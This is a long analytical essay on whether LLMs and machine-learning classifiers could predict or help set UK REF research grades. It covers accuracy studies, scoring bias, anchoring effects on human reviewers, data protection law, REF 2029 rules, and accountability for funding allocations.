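Universities produce their own confidential grades when they choose work for the REF, and two studies have used them. Langfeldt et al. obtained grades for 58 articles from Sheffield's former Information School. Two colleagues had reviewed each article, and senior staff had then chosen its final grade from four levels. The researchers removed author and journal names, then had ChatGPT 4o, ChatGPT 4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash score each article 30 times.

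All the correlations were positive, and ChatGPT's were moderate, but the scores were a poor guide to the level of any one article. When Gemini received the articles as PDFs, it gave 3* in 95% of its 1,740 runs. ChatGPT 4o's scores from the full text varied more, yet none of the 58 articles averaged below 3.0, although the school had put 20 of them in its two lowest levels. The individual scores that the researchers list give ChatGPT averages of about 3.1, 3.2, 3.6 and 3.7 for the four levels. It separated the upper two levels from the lower two fairly well, but hardly distinguished the best articles from the good ones, and most of the REF money depends on that distinction.

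*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) used 98 health articles, each graded by two to four specialists for a university's REF preparations. Three open models received the full texts, also without names. Depending on the model and the wording of the prompt, 45% to 64% of the models' grades matched the specialists' rounded average. Most of the human grades were close to 3*, so always giving 3* would also have been right for many of the articles.

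They also compared the models' reasons for their grades with the specialists' reasons. When a model had graded an article too low, its report covered 76% to 79% of the strengths that the specialists had mentioned, counting a partial match as half. When a model had graded an article too high, its report covered only 20% to 24% of the weaknesses, and 10% to 16% of the weaknesses in the method. Another LLM made these comparisons and nobody has checked them against human judgements, but the difference is large.

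The Sheffield reports show a similar pattern. In one case, the human reviewers wrote that a study's results might be useful where it was done but were unlikely to matter elsewhere. Gemini's report mentioned the small sample and limited generality but called the work internationally excellent. Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that LLMs rely on how authors present their work, and authors rarely write that their topic is unimportant. A human reviewer can also consider how the field views the topic.

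A smaller test by a different group was less encouraging. *Paper Circle* (2026) tested how well four open models could predict reviewers' ratings of 50 papers submitted to the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024. The correlations were generally below 0.25. With only 50 papers, the true correlations could be quite a bit higher, and reviewers at such conferences often disagree. Still, a result from outside Thelwall's circle of co-authors is useful, since so much of the evidence depends on their prompts and data.

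### Whether the full text helps

In the Sheffield study, giving the LLMs the full text made no consistent difference to the quality of their scores, even though an abstract leaves out most of what a reviewer needs to judge rigour. Complete PDFs, the only format that included the figures, produced one of the lowest correlations. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the LLMs were guessing the grade rather than evaluating the article.

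The results support this for abstracts. ChatGPT criticised one article for not describing its participants and data coding in enough detail, although the full text described both. A person who had read only the abstract would know that the details might be elsewhere. The models' use of the full text is harder to judge, because 58 articles are too few to detect a modest improvement. But if a model used the methods section as an expert does, the improvement should be more than modest.

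In the earlier example of the solar catalyst, the authors had not used carbon-13 to check where the methanol came from. An LLM given only the abstract could not determine whether they had done so. Given the full text, it could in principle report that the check was missing, but Preiss and Yang's figures suggest that the models they tested would often have failed to do so.

### Leniency and bias

The same LLM can be stricter in one field than another. The table compares the panels' average grades with Gemma's average scores in the August 2025 study.

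| UoA | Panels | Gemma | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2.84 | 2.70 | 0.14 |
| Clinical Medicine | 3.28 | 2.97 | 0.31 |
| Physics | 3.39 | 2.95 | 0.44 |
| Business and Management Studies | 3.05 | 2.55 | 0.50 |
| Engineering | 3.24 | 2.59 | 0.65 |
| Architecture, Built Environment and Planning | 3.14 | 2.41 | 0.73 |

Gemma's average score did not exceed 3.0 for any of the 8,939 articles in Business and Management, so none would have been graded 4* without rescaling. Thelwall and Yaghi found that ChatGPT 4o-mini gave higher scores than the panels in the health and natural sciences and lower scores in architecture and sport.

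Ranking each UoA separately removes these differences between UoAs, but not differences between subjects within a UoA. For example, Thelwall and Yaghi suggest that ChatGPT's confidence may be different for pure mathematics than for applied mathematics and statistics, and one panel grades all three.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, looked for such differences in 73,489 health and life science articles from 15 journals. Among abstracts scored by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the word "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the higher-scoring half and 3.2% of the lower-scoring half. The word "questionnaire" appeared in 1.8% and 5.3%, respectively. This doesn't prove bias, because the virus research may have been better, and REF panels also tended to give lower grades to some kinds of survey and interview research.

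GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively high scores to virus research, while Gemma 3 27B gave relatively high scores to machine learning. They can't both match the scores experts would give, so at least one is biased. The topics that each model scored relatively highly also changed when it had the full text instead of only the abstract.

Thelwall and Kurt (2025), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, examined 117,650 articles from 26 fields. ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to articles that had more citations, appeared in journals with higher citation rates, or had authors from large Western countries. It gave lower scores to older articles and those with short abstracts. Without human grades, it is unclear how much these differences in scores reflect quality.

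Writing style may matter too. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, analysed 99,277 REF articles and found that long, complex abstracts were more strongly associated with high ChatGPT scores than with high REF scores in many subjects. But their REF scores were departmental averages, which weaken any association with an individual article's features. In the two-department example, a correlation of 0.20 between complexity and the real grades would shrink to 0.08. Some of this difference may therefore come from the method. If ChatGPT does prefer such abstracts, authors could easily exploit this by rewriting theirs.

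### Newer models and a better test

These results provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, because the Sheffield researchers ran their tests in March 2025, the open models that Preiss and Yang used date from 2024, and ChatGPT-5 mini was never the largest model of its generation. Newer models may well do better. In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, ChatGPT-5's scores for departments' environment statements in communication, media and library studies correlated at 0.81 with the panel's, compared with 0.68 for ChatGPT 4o-mini. So we shouldn't conclude that LLMs can't find a flaw in a method or give a low grade when it is deserved.

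Testing the newest models against departmental averages would not settle the question, though. A more capable model might judge articles better, but it might also be better at recognising the work of strong departments, and either would raise the correlation.

A decisive test needs the secret grades of many individual articles. With 58 articles and a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.2 either side, and narrowing it to 0.05 either side would take about 860 articles per UoA. Universities could reach that number sooner by pooling their internal grades, but the REF 2029 panels will produce far more grades, and their assessors are chosen for the task.

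The articles should be newer than the model's training data, so that the data can't include their later citations, prizes or reviews. For REF 2029, researchers could use a model whose training data ended in 2027 and test it on articles from 2028, leaving out any that had appeared earlier as preprints. They would submit each article twice, once in full and once as an abstract, with names and journals removed. They would also fix the prompt, the number of runs and the rule for converting scores into grades before seeing any panel grades.

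Confidentiality need not prevent testing large language models on the REF articles and grades. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) scored confidential applications with Gemma 3 27B, which UK Research and Innovation, the national funder, made available in a secure environment at the researchers' request. The REF team could test open models in the same way. Testing the leading commercial models would require their developers' agreement, because the articles and grades would have to stay under the REF team's control.

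The most informative result would be the correlation within each department. A grader that only recognises departments gives all of Department A's articles the same grade, so it can't distinguish A's 4* articles from its 3* ones. If a model ranked articles within departments about as well as a second group of experts, and did clearly better with the full text than with the abstract, it would probably be responding to the quality of the work. If the correlation within departments were close to zero, the earlier studies would mostly have measured how well LLMs recognise strong departments.

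## What human sign-off adds

Neither the Wolverhampton classifiers nor the LLMs that researchers have tested grade well enough to work unsupervised, so most proposals for using them include human sign-off, meaning that a person must adopt or change a predicted grade before it counts. A panel member who reads an article and settles on 3* before looking at the prediction acts as a second judge, but sign-off can also mean quickly approving a screen of 50 predictions, which adds no second judgment.

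### What a check can catch

With active learning, the Wolverhampton models could have graded 3,688 articles with 85% accuracy. About 553 of those grades would have been wrong, meaning they differed from the panel's. If panel members checked the predictions and caught half of the errors, about 277 would remain. If they reread every article to catch the rest, the predictions would save no time.

Checking can also introduce errors. If the same reviewers change 5% of the 3,135 correct predictions, they add 157 wrong grades, for a total of about 434. If they change 9%, they add slightly more errors than they remove, and the panel would do better to accept the predictions unchanged.

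One comment in Thelwall and colleagues' focus groups was that some panel members might need only ten minutes to score an output. At that speed, reading all 3,688 articles once would take about 615 hours. Two-minute checks would take 123 hours, but most of the time saved would come from cutting the reading that finds mistakes. Two minutes is only enough for the abstract and a glance at the figures, so a reviewer would be unlikely to notice that the carbon-13 test was missing from the solar catalyst study.

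### When the panel sees the prediction

In the fastest design, the reader sees the prediction before the article and looks for reasons to disagree. Thelwall and colleagues describe a related option in which a prediction replaces the third reviewer, or the second if there are only two. The remaining reviewers could overrule the prediction, and might decide how long to spend on an article based on how likely the prediction was to be correct. The team thought this might save a little time, but also recommended that predictions not reduce the number of reviewers, which rules out most of that saving. A focus group suggestion was to replace one of two readers with a prediction, provided the panel kept the same number of assessors to maintain breadth.

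If readers grade first and see the prediction afterwards, they save no time, but the panel has a record of their grades from before the software could influence them. A reader who sees an unexpected prediction may also reread the article to look for something they missed.

A prediction can also break ties between readers. Suppose two readers disagree on a fifth of the articles, one giving 3* and the other 4*, and the prediction matches the more accurate grade in 60% of these cases. A coin toss would match it in 50%, so using predictions instead would give the more accurate grade to an additional 2% of all articles. A good third reader might do better. Nobody has published the model's accuracy on articles that divide readers, and it may well be lower than its overall accuracy. The prediction also effectively determines the grade in these cases, though only between two grades that people have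 already given.

At the end of the exercise, software could compare the finished grades with its predictions and flag those that differ. Checking the 402 highest-confidence predictions in Chemistry would flag about 60 articles. Because the panel would reread only articles whose grades differ from the predictions, most changes would bring a grade closer to the prediction. Even if the readers changed 15 of the 60 grades at random, agreement with the model would probably rise without any improvement in the grades. The panel could reduce this problem by mixing the flagged articles with others and not telling the readers which ones were flagged.

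The Wolverhampton team expected its advisory option, which lets each panel choose among these uses, to improve grades without saving time. The trial did not test whether grades would improve, because no panel member saw a prediction while grading an article.

Some focus group participants argued that using predictions to support assessors carried little risk and continued existing practice. Participants suggested using the predictions to find borderline articles that need another reader, to help align standards within a panel, or to replace requests for advice from another panel, which may have caused delays in 2021. They also wanted rules on when assessors could see the predictions, to limit their influence. One objection was that late predictions would be unfair, because the panel would already have settled some borderline articles without them. Showing predictions from the start would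 treat articles more equally but give the software more influence over assessors.

### How a suggested grade affects experts

Anchoring is the pull that an initial number has on later judgments, and automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. In the closest experiment to research grading, which EducationHQ attributes to Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos, more than 1,300 teachers in Greece received student work with a suggested score, labelled as coming from either AI or another teacher.

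Teachers saw a suggested score of five out of ten before giving their own marks. According to PsyPost, an objective checklist showed that one piece of work deserved eight and another deserved two. When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' marks were 22% further from the correct one if the suggestion was labelled as AI, The Educator reports in *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*.

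The 22% is the effect of the AI label beyond any influence a colleague's wrong score had, so it doesn't show how many errors the teachers missed. The teachers also had a checklist that gave the right answer. REF panel members have no such checklist, so they would find it harder to prove a prediction wrong, though they can discuss the article with a colleague.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to do so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first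 estimate, though more experienced experts relied less on the AI.

Both findings are relevant to REF panel members, who are also experienced but have hundreds of articles to read. The experts did not repeat the task without AI, so some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency.

Assessors can still be swayed by a number they see after grading. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) describes an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues in which staff at US medical schools scored submissions and then saw scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had set these scores at random, above or below the reviewer's own. 47% of the reviewers changed their scores, and all but one of about 185 changes went towards the number shown. This is worrying for any design that shows a prediction, but the reviewers thought the scores came from fellow experts, whose opinions they had good reason to consider.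 They might have given less weight to software.

The opposite worry is that people who grade first won't change their grades. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, asked 108 researchers to review a fake computer science paper. Some saw an animated chart frozen on an early frame, which made the results look weak. After they scored the paper, the experimenters blamed a technical error and showed them the full animation. Their revised scores were not significantly lower than those of reviewers who had seen the working chart from the start. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, and a corrected result is a much better reason to change a grade than a prediction is. But the finding suggests that panel members who grade first would still respond to good evidence.

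People may also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. About 45% of each sample rejected correct AI advice, while 9% of one and 4% of the other followed incorrect advice. If panel members were nearly as sceptical, their checks would make an accurate set of predictions worse.

These results may conflict partly because the studies used different kinds of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online workers or gave experts an unfamiliar task. When experts did something close to their real job, the bias was much weaker or absent. This finding is the best reason to expect REF panels to resist wrong predictions.

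The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Some features of the REF could increase it. Originality is hard to verify, and nobody outside the panel can question an individual grade because grades are secret.

On balance, it is safer for assessors to grade an article before they see the AI's prediction. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied too heavily on an AI less often when they were asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. It also cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, although they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An LLM's report on an article may therefore be a poor safeguard. Preiss and Yang found that such reports cover the strengths that experts mention much better than the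 weaknesses, so an assessor checking a 4* prediction against the LLM's own report would see few reasons to lower it.

### The ICLR trial

Software can also comment on a reviewer's reasoning without suggesting a grade. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built from five LLMs posted comments that only the reviewer and the conference organisers could see. The comments asked for detail where a criticism was vague, pointed to parts of the paper that the reviewer seemed to have missed, or suggested rewording an unprofessional remark. The system did not receive the reviewer's scores, and reviewers could ignore its comments.

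Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. Two AI researchers then compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. (All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions.)

Feedback had little effect on scores. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers in the feedback group changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% in the control group, and the average change did not differ significantly between the groups. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

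The trial shows that many reviewers will act on an LLM's comments and can do so without shifting scores much overall. It provides little evidence about sign-off, because the reviewers had no predicted grade to accept or reject, and nobody tested whether the changed scores were more accurate. Better-written reviews would also matter less in the REF, where authors never see them. A panel could still use a similar tool to prompt readers to reconsider vague criticisms before an article is discussed.

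The small effect on scores may depend on how narrowly the organisers limited the LLMs' role. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites a comparison in which AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.14 higher than human reviews of the same paper.

### What the law counts as human involvement

UK data protection law regulates important decisions about people that software makes without "meaningful human involvement", a phrase introduced by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general ban, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive system of safeguards.

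The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the change in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the rules on automated decision-making (ADM) apply only to a decision about a person that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them and involves no meaningful human input. Human input is meaningful only if someone reviews the decision while they can still change it, has the authority to do so, understands the system's limits and considers the relevant information. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. The ICO also tells organisations to record how a person was involved.

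This guidance may change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as a draft under consultation that will inform a statutory code of practice. Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reported in August that the ICO was still preparing the code.

The ICO's findings on recruitment show how sign-off can fail. Most of the employers it studied thought they used automated scores only to support decisions, because a manager chose which candidates went forward. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Panel members with hundreds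 of articles might do the same by reading those with a predicted grade of 4* closely and accepting the 2* predictions after a glance.

The law probably doesn't cover REF grades. The Act's section on automated decisions doesn't mention research assessment. The grades of individual articles also stay secret, so it is hard to argue that a grade is a decision that significantly affects a particular person.

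There are also arguments that the law does apply. The Wolverhampton inputs include authors' citation records, which are information about people, and the ICO lists employment and reputation among the things a significant decision may affect. If every output in a department received the same grade, anyone could work out each article's grade from the profile. The law is more likely to cover a university's internal grading, especially if managers use AI scores of named researchers' work to decide promotions.

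If the rules did apply to predicted grades that nobody had meaningfully reviewed, the responsible organisation would have to tell the researchers about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A funder that wanted to keep grades secret would therefore have a strong reason to have people review them meaningfully.

### Two universities' rules

The REF 2029 rules bar panels from using AI to judge research, and the London School of Economics (LSE) and the University of Liverpool have written rules for their own REF preparations. LSE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in REF Preparations* permits uses such as finding eligible outputs and drafting documents, but does not list grading among them. AI-generated content needs "substantive human intervention", which includes checking, editing and final approval. Staff must record the tools and prompts they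 used, the purpose, and how they validated the results.

The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* rules out using generative AI to make decisions. Only the responsible REF groups will judge research quality and choose what to submit. Staff may still use generative AI to analyse citation patterns and model possible final submissions.

Liverpool's rule specifies who is responsible, but not what they may see before they decide. A model of the final submission usually needs an expected grade for each article. If human readers supply the grades, the model only does the calculations. If AI estimates them, the group may see the predictions before its discussion begins. LSE's records would help an auditor find out whether this had happened, but a note that someone validated a result doesn't show whether they would have reached the same conclusion without seeing it.

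### Records that would test sign-off

For each article, a panel would need to save the grade the reader gave before seeing the prediction, as well as the predicted grade and the final grade. It could then calculate an override rate, the share of predictions that people changed. An earlier ICO text says that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation, and a very low override rate would suggest that they do.

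The rate at which reviewers change predicted grades is most informative alongside the model's known accuracy. If reviewers changed only 3% of the 3,688 predictions (111 grades), 442 of the 553 errors would remain even if every change was correct. At a rate of 15%, the number of changes would match the number of errors, but reviewers might still have changed the wrong grades.

The same records would show how far readers move towards a prediction. Rosbach and colleagues describe a standard measure, the weight of advice:

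weight of advice = (final grade − first grade) / (predicted grade − first grade)

REF panels use a 13-point scale internally, so small changes in a grade can be measured. If a reader first gives an article 8, sees a prediction of 11 and settles on 9, they gave the prediction a weight of (9 − 8) / (11 − 8), or one third. A weight of 0 means the reader ignored the prediction, and 1 means they adopted it. The weight is undefined if the first grade and the prediction are the same. In other settings, people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average. Ideally, panel members would give much more weight to correct predictions than to wrong ones.

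To tell which predictions were correct, the organisers would need experts to re-grade a random sample of signed-off articles without seeing the prediction or the panel's grade. Because experts disagree anyway, the organisers would also need a comparison group of articles that the panel had graded without predictions. If the panel assigned articles to the two groups at random, about 900 in each would usually be enough to detect a change in agreement with the blind graders from 80% to 85%. This would test the Wolverhampton team's expectation that predictions improve grades.

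In a pilot where no grade counted, the organisers could also plant wrong predictions, as the researchers did with the Greek teachers. Most should be only one grade too high or too low, because reviewers would too easily catch a 2* prediction for an obviously outstanding article. If reviewers corrected 50 out of 100 planted errors, their true success rate would probably be between 40% and 60%. At that rate, they would leave about 220 to 330 of the 553 errors uncorrected, not counting any correct grades they changed by mistake.

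## Rules, accountability and consent in deciding funding

REF 2029 panel members will not be asked to approve predicted grades. Salmon reports that the final rules of 11 November 2026 bar them from uploading content to an AI tool or using AI to generate judgements on quality. The rules leave open who could allow predicted grades in a later exercise, and what a university could then do about a grade it thought wrong.

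### What the rules cover

The first ban covers uploading articles to a chatbot, and the second covers asking for a grade. A panel member who pastes in an article to get a summary breaks only the first, while one who describes the article from memory and asks whether it sounds like 4* breaks only the second.

A ban on uploading any submitted file spares panel members from working out which ones they can share. Most submitted articles are already public, but the REF 2029 guidance provides for confidential outputs, work awaiting publication and impact case studies that contain confidential information. REF 2029's *Panel criteria and working methods* also includes a confidentiality and information security agreement.

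According to Roberts, AI may still help with internal administration, but it isn't obvious what counts as administration. For example, the panel criteria include lists of research specialisms for allocating outputs to assessors. Using software to do this matching would probably count as administration, although an article's grade can depend on who reads it.

Universities seem to have more freedom. Each needs a code of practice that explains, among other things, how it selects outputs and how it follows responsible research assessment (a set of principles for using indicators carefully and fairly). None of the code's required headings mentions AI, but a university that chose articles partly by their AI scores would presumably have to say so under one of those two topics. Some universities, such as the University of Liverpool, have ruled this out. Others could use AI to help choose the articles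 they submit, even though the panels that read them are not allowed to use it. The REF team plans to issue audit guidance in spring 2027, according to REF 2029, and could use it to require universities to keep records of such scores.

The bans also have to last until the panels finish in late 2029. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), which include recommendations for funders, reached their fourth version in October 2026. The REF team has less room than the Commission to revise its rules as tools improve. It may clarify details, but it has promised to publish the criteria and procedures well before universities submit (REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions*). Letting panels use predicted grades in 2029 would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

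### What universities do, and what their staff think of it

The main evidence on practice comes from *REF-AI. Exploring the potential of generative AI for REF2029* (December 2025), a study that Watermeyer led for Research England. According to the University of Bristol's *REF-AI project* page, between May and August 2025 the researchers held focus groups with staff who had REF responsibilities, interviewed senior leaders, read universities' AI policies and ran an online survey.

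Some of the 16 universities used generative AI to collect evidence of research impact and help write it up. Others had built their own tools to streamline REF work, or used AI to review and score their research. These AI scores are hard to check because the panels' grades are secret, so a university can compare them only with its own reviewers' grades or with a department's published profile. If its reviewers tend to undervalue some kind of work, a tool that also undervalues it will look accurate.

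Nearly 400 academics and professional services staff answered the survey. Between 54% and 75% strongly disagreed with each use of AI it covered. The table combines figures from the University of Bristol and Times Higher Education.

| Use of AI | Response |
|---|---|
| Universities assess their own outputs | Two thirds strongly disagreed |
| Panels assess outputs | Three quarters strongly disagreed |
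| Panels assess impact case studies | 86% disagreed |
| Universities develop impact case studies | 23% in favour, the most for any use |

(The 86% must include milder disagreement, since strong disagreement never exceeded 75%.)

The project page calls the survey "sector-wide" but gives no sampling method. If staff chose whether to take part, people with strong views were probably more likely to answer. If strong opponents were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the three quarters of respondents who strongly opposed AI grading by panels would correspond to 60% of all staff, and the two thirds who strongly opposed its use inside universities would correspond to half. The finding that most staff strongly oppose its use by panels would therefore hold even with quite a large bias, but the finding about universities' own use is less secure.

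The overall figures may also understate opposition among academics, because professional services staff tended to be much more enthusiastic. Opposition was concentrated in the arts, humanities and social sciences and among people who didn't use the tools. Staff at post-92 universities (mostly former polytechnics), which have much less money for REF preparation, were more favourable, as were senior staff. A vice-chancellor's agreement to a new system would therefore be poor evidence that the university's researchers accept it.

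Respondents might answer differently if they knew how much a tool would save or how often it was wrong. One reader of the Times Higher Education report wondered how many would still object if using AI in the REF helped protect their own jobs. Those who object to machine grading on principle presumably would, but those who only distrust current tools might not.

Writing for Wonkhe, Gadd and Parsons criticise how the study dealt with responsible research assessment. The study reported that interviewees seldom mentioned initiatives such as DORA, and found no clear view that using AI in the REF would conflict with them. Gadd and Parsons reply that interviewees may have seldom mentioned these principles only because they weren't prominent in the project's design. They fear that automated tools could bring metrics back into the REF "by stealth". This worry is reasonable, since ChatGPT's scores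 tend to correlate with citations and journal prestige even when it isn't given citation counts.

Gadd and Parsons also point out that four men wrote the report, three of them senior and white, and that its interviewees were concentrated in the Russell Group, which skews the views it presents. This skew weakens the study's claim that automation is inevitable, which came largely from interviews and consultations, but it doesn't affect the survey. For the next phase, they want Research England to hear from smaller institutions, equality experts and early-career researchers, who will have to work under whatever system emerges.

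### The debate of December 2026

A year later, speakers at a Universities UK conference largely agreed that the exercise after 2029 should be quite different. Christopher Smith, the incoming executive chair of Research England, said that thinking about future assessment was a critical priority but must not undermine REF 2029.

Salmon reports that Catriona Firth of Research England, who opposes experimenting within the REF, ruled out anything "completely radical and different" until the funders had tested it and were happy that it was robust and widely seen as robust. A model could prove accurate in testing and still lack the support of the people whose work it grades.

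Watermeyer and Wilsdon doubted that the ban on AI judgements could hold. In 2025, Watermeyer and colleagues had already relayed the view that panels' use of AI was a "fait accompli". Such predictions are weak evidence of what panel members will do, but the ban is hard to police because no one can watch more than a thousand experts read. If one in twenty secretly used AI, and two people read each output, almost 10% of outputs would have at least one reader who used it, or about 18,000 outputs in an exercise the size of REF 2021.

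Secret use would be worse than the advisory schemes, because each person might use a different tool and nobody would record its influence. That is a reason to enforce the rule better or test a supervised alternative, but it doesn't show that predictions are good enough to allow. Nicholas Caldwell, a computer scientist who commented on Gadd and Parsons's article, considers unsanctioned use by panels a research integrity issue.

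Gadd would scale back the REF. She thinks its most important function in future might be to show how healthy research is within universities, and that assessing research environments could become its most fundamental part. If panels no longer had to grade so many articles, there would be much less need to predict the grades.

Australia and New Zealand have gone further and ended their national exercises, Excellence in Research for Australia and the Performance-Based Research Fund. According to *AI could transform research assessment*, Australia's education department and research sector said in a transition plan that they hoped to find a "more modern, data-driven approach". That could mean anything from a table of citation counts to a model that assigns grades. Neither country's decision is evidence that such a replacement works. If the UK followed them, its funding bodies would still need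 a way to divide the block grant.

### Who would answer for a wrong allocation

Research England manages the REF team on behalf of four funding bodies, one for each UK nation. The funding bodies set the framework, and REF 2029's *Main panel responsibilities* makes the main panels responsible for academic judgement. The main panels approve the results, which the funding bodies then use to inform their funding decisions.

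Predicted grades don't fit easily into this arrangement. If a model graded a chemistry article that nobody had read, Main Panel B would have to answer for a judgement that none of its members had made. That would be reasonable only if the panel had tested the model and had the power to stop using it. A supplier could answer for faulty software, but the funding bodies would have to answer for deciding that 72% accuracy was good enough to replace some of the reading. They would be accepting more errors in exchange for a cheaper exercise.

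The four funding bodies might also disagree about whether to trust the predictions. Each submission gets one quality profile, which would combine predicted and panel grades. A funding body that distrusted the predictions couldn't remove them from its calculations unless the REF team gave it a second profile based only on panel grades.

Someone would also have to correct mistakes. Suppose a funder divides £100 million a year among universities with 20,000 funding units in total, and a data error leaves one university with 960 units instead of 1,000. It receives about £4.81 million a year instead of £5 million, and loses about £1.5 million over eight years. The other universities each gain only 0.2%, so they have little reason to look for the error, and recovering the money from all of them would be difficult. Holding back 0.2% of the fund each year would be enough to correct an error of this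 size.

Panels make mistakes, but hardly anyone is in a position to discover them. With prediction software, someone can discover a fault years later by rerunning it, so a funder that used predictions would need a rule for repaying funding allocated in error. The REF has so far operated without one.

### What a university could challenge

As in 2021, universities will have little basis for challenging grades in 2029. The REF team will publish explanations of how the panels make decisions, and the main panels' reports will follow in early 2030, but neither will explain the grade of a particular article. It would therefore be inconsistent to accept unexplained grades from panels but reject a model just because its grades are unexplained.

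Another reason to accept panels' judgments is that their members are researchers in the field who apply published criteria, which they developed in consultation with universities and their subject communities. A model has no such standing, so its authority would have to come from panels that chose to use it and from evidence that it worked.

The data would be the easiest part to open to challenge, and universities could check it without seeing any grades. Even the Wolverhampton team's carefully matched data contained a few wrong records and files. The REF team could send each university the citation count, author count and journal recorded for each of its articles, and allow a month for corrections. If an LLM did the grading, the university could also check that the model had received the right text.

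Challenging the grades themselves is much harder, because a university would need to see them and they are confidential. Publishing the software could also reveal some of them. A random forest often reproduces the grades of the articles it learned from, so anyone with the trained model and the articles' data could recover many of the panel's grades. If the funders used an open LLM with public instructions, anyone could work out the likely score of a colleague's article.

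An independent auditor could rerun the model in a secure facility. The auditor could then tell a university whether the software had worked as intended and how the university's results compared with those of similar universities, without releasing any grades.

Even if universities could see their predicted grades, an ordinary appeal would be unfair, because they would contest only the grades that were too low. In the invented example used earlier to compare measures of agreement, the panel's grades were worth 60 funding units, and predictions that were too high added 11.25. If the university won an appeal against every low prediction and kept the high ones, it would receive 71.25 units. For a fair appeal, the panel would have to reread all of the department's predicted articles, or a random sample of them, and the university would have to accept that its result might fall.

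### Unequal tools and outside suppliers

Most REF-AI interviewees warned that without a standard tool, AI would "bake in structural inequalities" between richer and poorer universities. For example, suppose a university must choose 100 of 200 articles, half of which the panel would grade 4* and half 3*. Choosing at random would earn it 62.5 funding units on average. Choosing the top half by a score that correlated at 0.5 with the articles' quality would select about 67 of the 4* articles and earn 75 units, or 20% more.

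The real benefit would be smaller, because universities already have colleagues and outside reviewers read the candidate articles. A tool could also reduce inequality between universities, since one that can't afford many reviewers has more to gain from a cheap AI score than one that already has several expert opinions on each article. This may be one reason for the greater enthusiasm at post-92 universities. The gap should narrow if a free model does nearly as well as one that a rich university spent a year building.

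The study recommends a shared, high-quality platform open to every institution. This would address unequal access, but every university would then be exposed to the same errors. If the platform's predictions were too low for interview studies, universities across the country might stop submitting them, and the panels would never have the chance to grade them differently. At present, one university's better judgement may offset another's mistake. A shared platform should therefore offer more than one model and show where their predictions differ.

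A funder that used a commercial model in grading would also depend on the model's supplier. The REF already buys citation data, but panels that use it treat it as a minor aid. Replacing one LLM with another could change the grades, since Thelwall found that two open models favoured different research topics. If a company withdrew its model halfway through the exercise, articles assessed before and after the change would be held to different standards.

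Gadd and Parsons ask how anyone could ensure transparency in a system built on proprietary models. A contract could fix the version for the whole exercise and allow independent testing, but an open model that the funding bodies run on their own computers would be safer, even if it were somewhat less accurate. It would also keep confidential submissions away from outside companies. Either way, the funding bodies should recruit enough assessors to finish the exercise without the software. Otherwise they couldn't stop using a faulty model partway through, and a supplier could use this to charge more for the next contract.

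### Using predictions in some fields only

Under REF 2029's guiding principles, assessment should be consistent, but approaches may differ where disciplines differ. Citation data is a precedent, since Main Panel A uses it and Main Panel D does not. A later exercise could use predictions in Clinical Medicine and leave them out of History. This would fit both the survey, where opposition was concentrated in the arts, humanities and social sciences, and the results of the Wolverhampton models, which did worst in the arts and humanities.

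Citation data is only a partial precedent, because a panel that consults it still reads the article, whereas a model that assigns grades would replace some of the reading. A field's average grade might then depend partly on how its articles were graded, as in Italy. If the funding bodies let grades affect how much money each field receives, a model that grades Chemistry articles too highly could reduce History's funding. They could prevent this by fixing each field's share before grading begins.

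Universities might also move articles between UoAs. A much-cited article on battery materials could suit either Chemistry or Engineering. If only Chemistry used predictions, a university would have a reason to submit it there, since citations tend to raise a predicted grade. The REF 2029 rules would limit this, because universities must be able to justify the UoA they choose for each output. But a university could easily justify either choice for an article that fits both.

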